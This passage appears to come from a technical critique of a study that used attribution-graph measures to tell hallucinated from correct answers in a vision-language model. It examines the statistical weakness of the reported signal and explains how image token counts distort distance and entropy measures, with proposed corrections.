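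| Measure | Correct | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Path depth, in nodes | 3.138 | 3.129 |
| Layer span of a path | 32.30 | 32.34 |
| Token distance between the ends of a path | 69.6 | 64.5 |
| Entropy of feature contributions | 3.748 | 3.705 |
| Share of the strongest feature | 0.050 | 0.053 |

The last three differences are statistically significant but small. A logistic regression on the five measures reached an AUC of 0.68, so it would rank a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 68% of the time. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 0.60.

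The random classifier in the same test had an AUC of 0.55 instead of the 0.50 expected on average from guessing, which shows how noisy a sample of this size can be. For 100 hallucinated and 50 correct answers, a standard approximation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.59 to 0.77 around the result of 0.68 (arithmetic). There seems to be a signal, but it is too weak for judging individual answers, and Damianos and colleagues call the results preliminary.

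The wording of the questions might also explain some of it. *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a similar task by training classifiers on only the words of the question and answer. Classifiers that used the paper's graphs did better in all three models, but those graphs record correlations between neurons, so the result may not hold for attribution graphs. A classifier based on prompt length and wording would be a useful baseline for the HaloQuest test.

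Larger studies of text graphs found stronger signals, though not always the same ones. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) compared 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each dataset and found that correct answers had deeper graphs. In the HaloQuest sample, depth hardly differed.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, detected faulty steps in arithmetic with an AUC of 0.92. Their arithmetic classifier had an AUC of only 0.57 on word problems, compared with 0.70 for one trained on word problems. They used the same language model and transcoders for both kinds of problem, and no images.

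### How image tokens distort measures of shape

Token distance is the number of positions between the two ends of a path, so it depends on how many tokens the processor gives an image. Inserting a 256-token image between two words ten positions apart puts them 266 apart. The same image at Gemma 4's highest token budget would put them 1,099 apart.

The next table shows how this affects the average path length for a square image followed by 20 text tokens. It assumes that every path ends at the last text token, that paths starting in the text have an average length of 10, and that the starting points of the other paths are spread evenly over the image. The image sizes are Gemma 4's token counts at budgets of 70, 280 and 1,120, and the middle count is also Gemma 3's.

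| | 64 image tokens | 256 image tokens | 1,089 image tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the image to the answer | 51.5 | 147.5 | 564 |
| Mean token distance, 43% of paths from the image | 27.8 | 69.1 | 248.2 |
| Mean token distance, 40% of paths from the image | 26.6 | 65.0 | 231.6 |

These figures are all calculated, using two percentages invented to bring the middle column close to the published 69.6 and 64.5. Under these assumptions, a small change in the share of paths that start in the image is enough to produce a gap of about four positions. Damianos and colleagues interpret their gap as a sign that hallucinated answers depend on more local context. Slightly less use of the image, or shorter prompts or answers, could produce the same numbers.

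Changing the resolution shifts the mean distance far more than hallucination does. A rule that flags any answer with a mean distance below 67 would flag every answer at 64 image tokens and none at 1,089.

One correction is to count each image as a single position when measuring distance and to report the share of paths from the image separately. In the example, the two means become 14.3 and 14.0 at every resolution, and the separate shares show the difference between 43% and 40%. Paths between two image tokens need their own measure because the sequence runs row by row. In Gemma 3, the token directly below another is 16 positions later, while the token beside it is one position away. Measuring distance on the grid, as a fraction of the image's width and height, avoids this distortion.

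The number of image tokens can also affect the entropy and the share of the strongest feature. If the calculation counts copies of a feature separately, and a higher resolution splits every contribution into four equal parts, the entropy rises by ln 4, or about 1.39, and the strongest feature's share falls to a quarter of its previous value. That rise in entropy is more than 30 times the published gap between correct and hallucinated answers. Merging each feature's copies before the calculation removes this effect.

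Path depth and layer span depend on the model, but not directly on the number of positions. A span of 32 layers is almost the whole of Gemma-3-4B but only half of a 64-layer model, so comparisons between models should use span as a fraction of the model's layers. The node cap can affect all five measures because it covers a smaller share of a larger graph.

A simple check is to trace the same picture and question at two resolutions that lead to the same answer. If a corrected measure still differs more between the two resolutions than between correct and hallucinated answers, it isn't ready for comparisons across resolutions.
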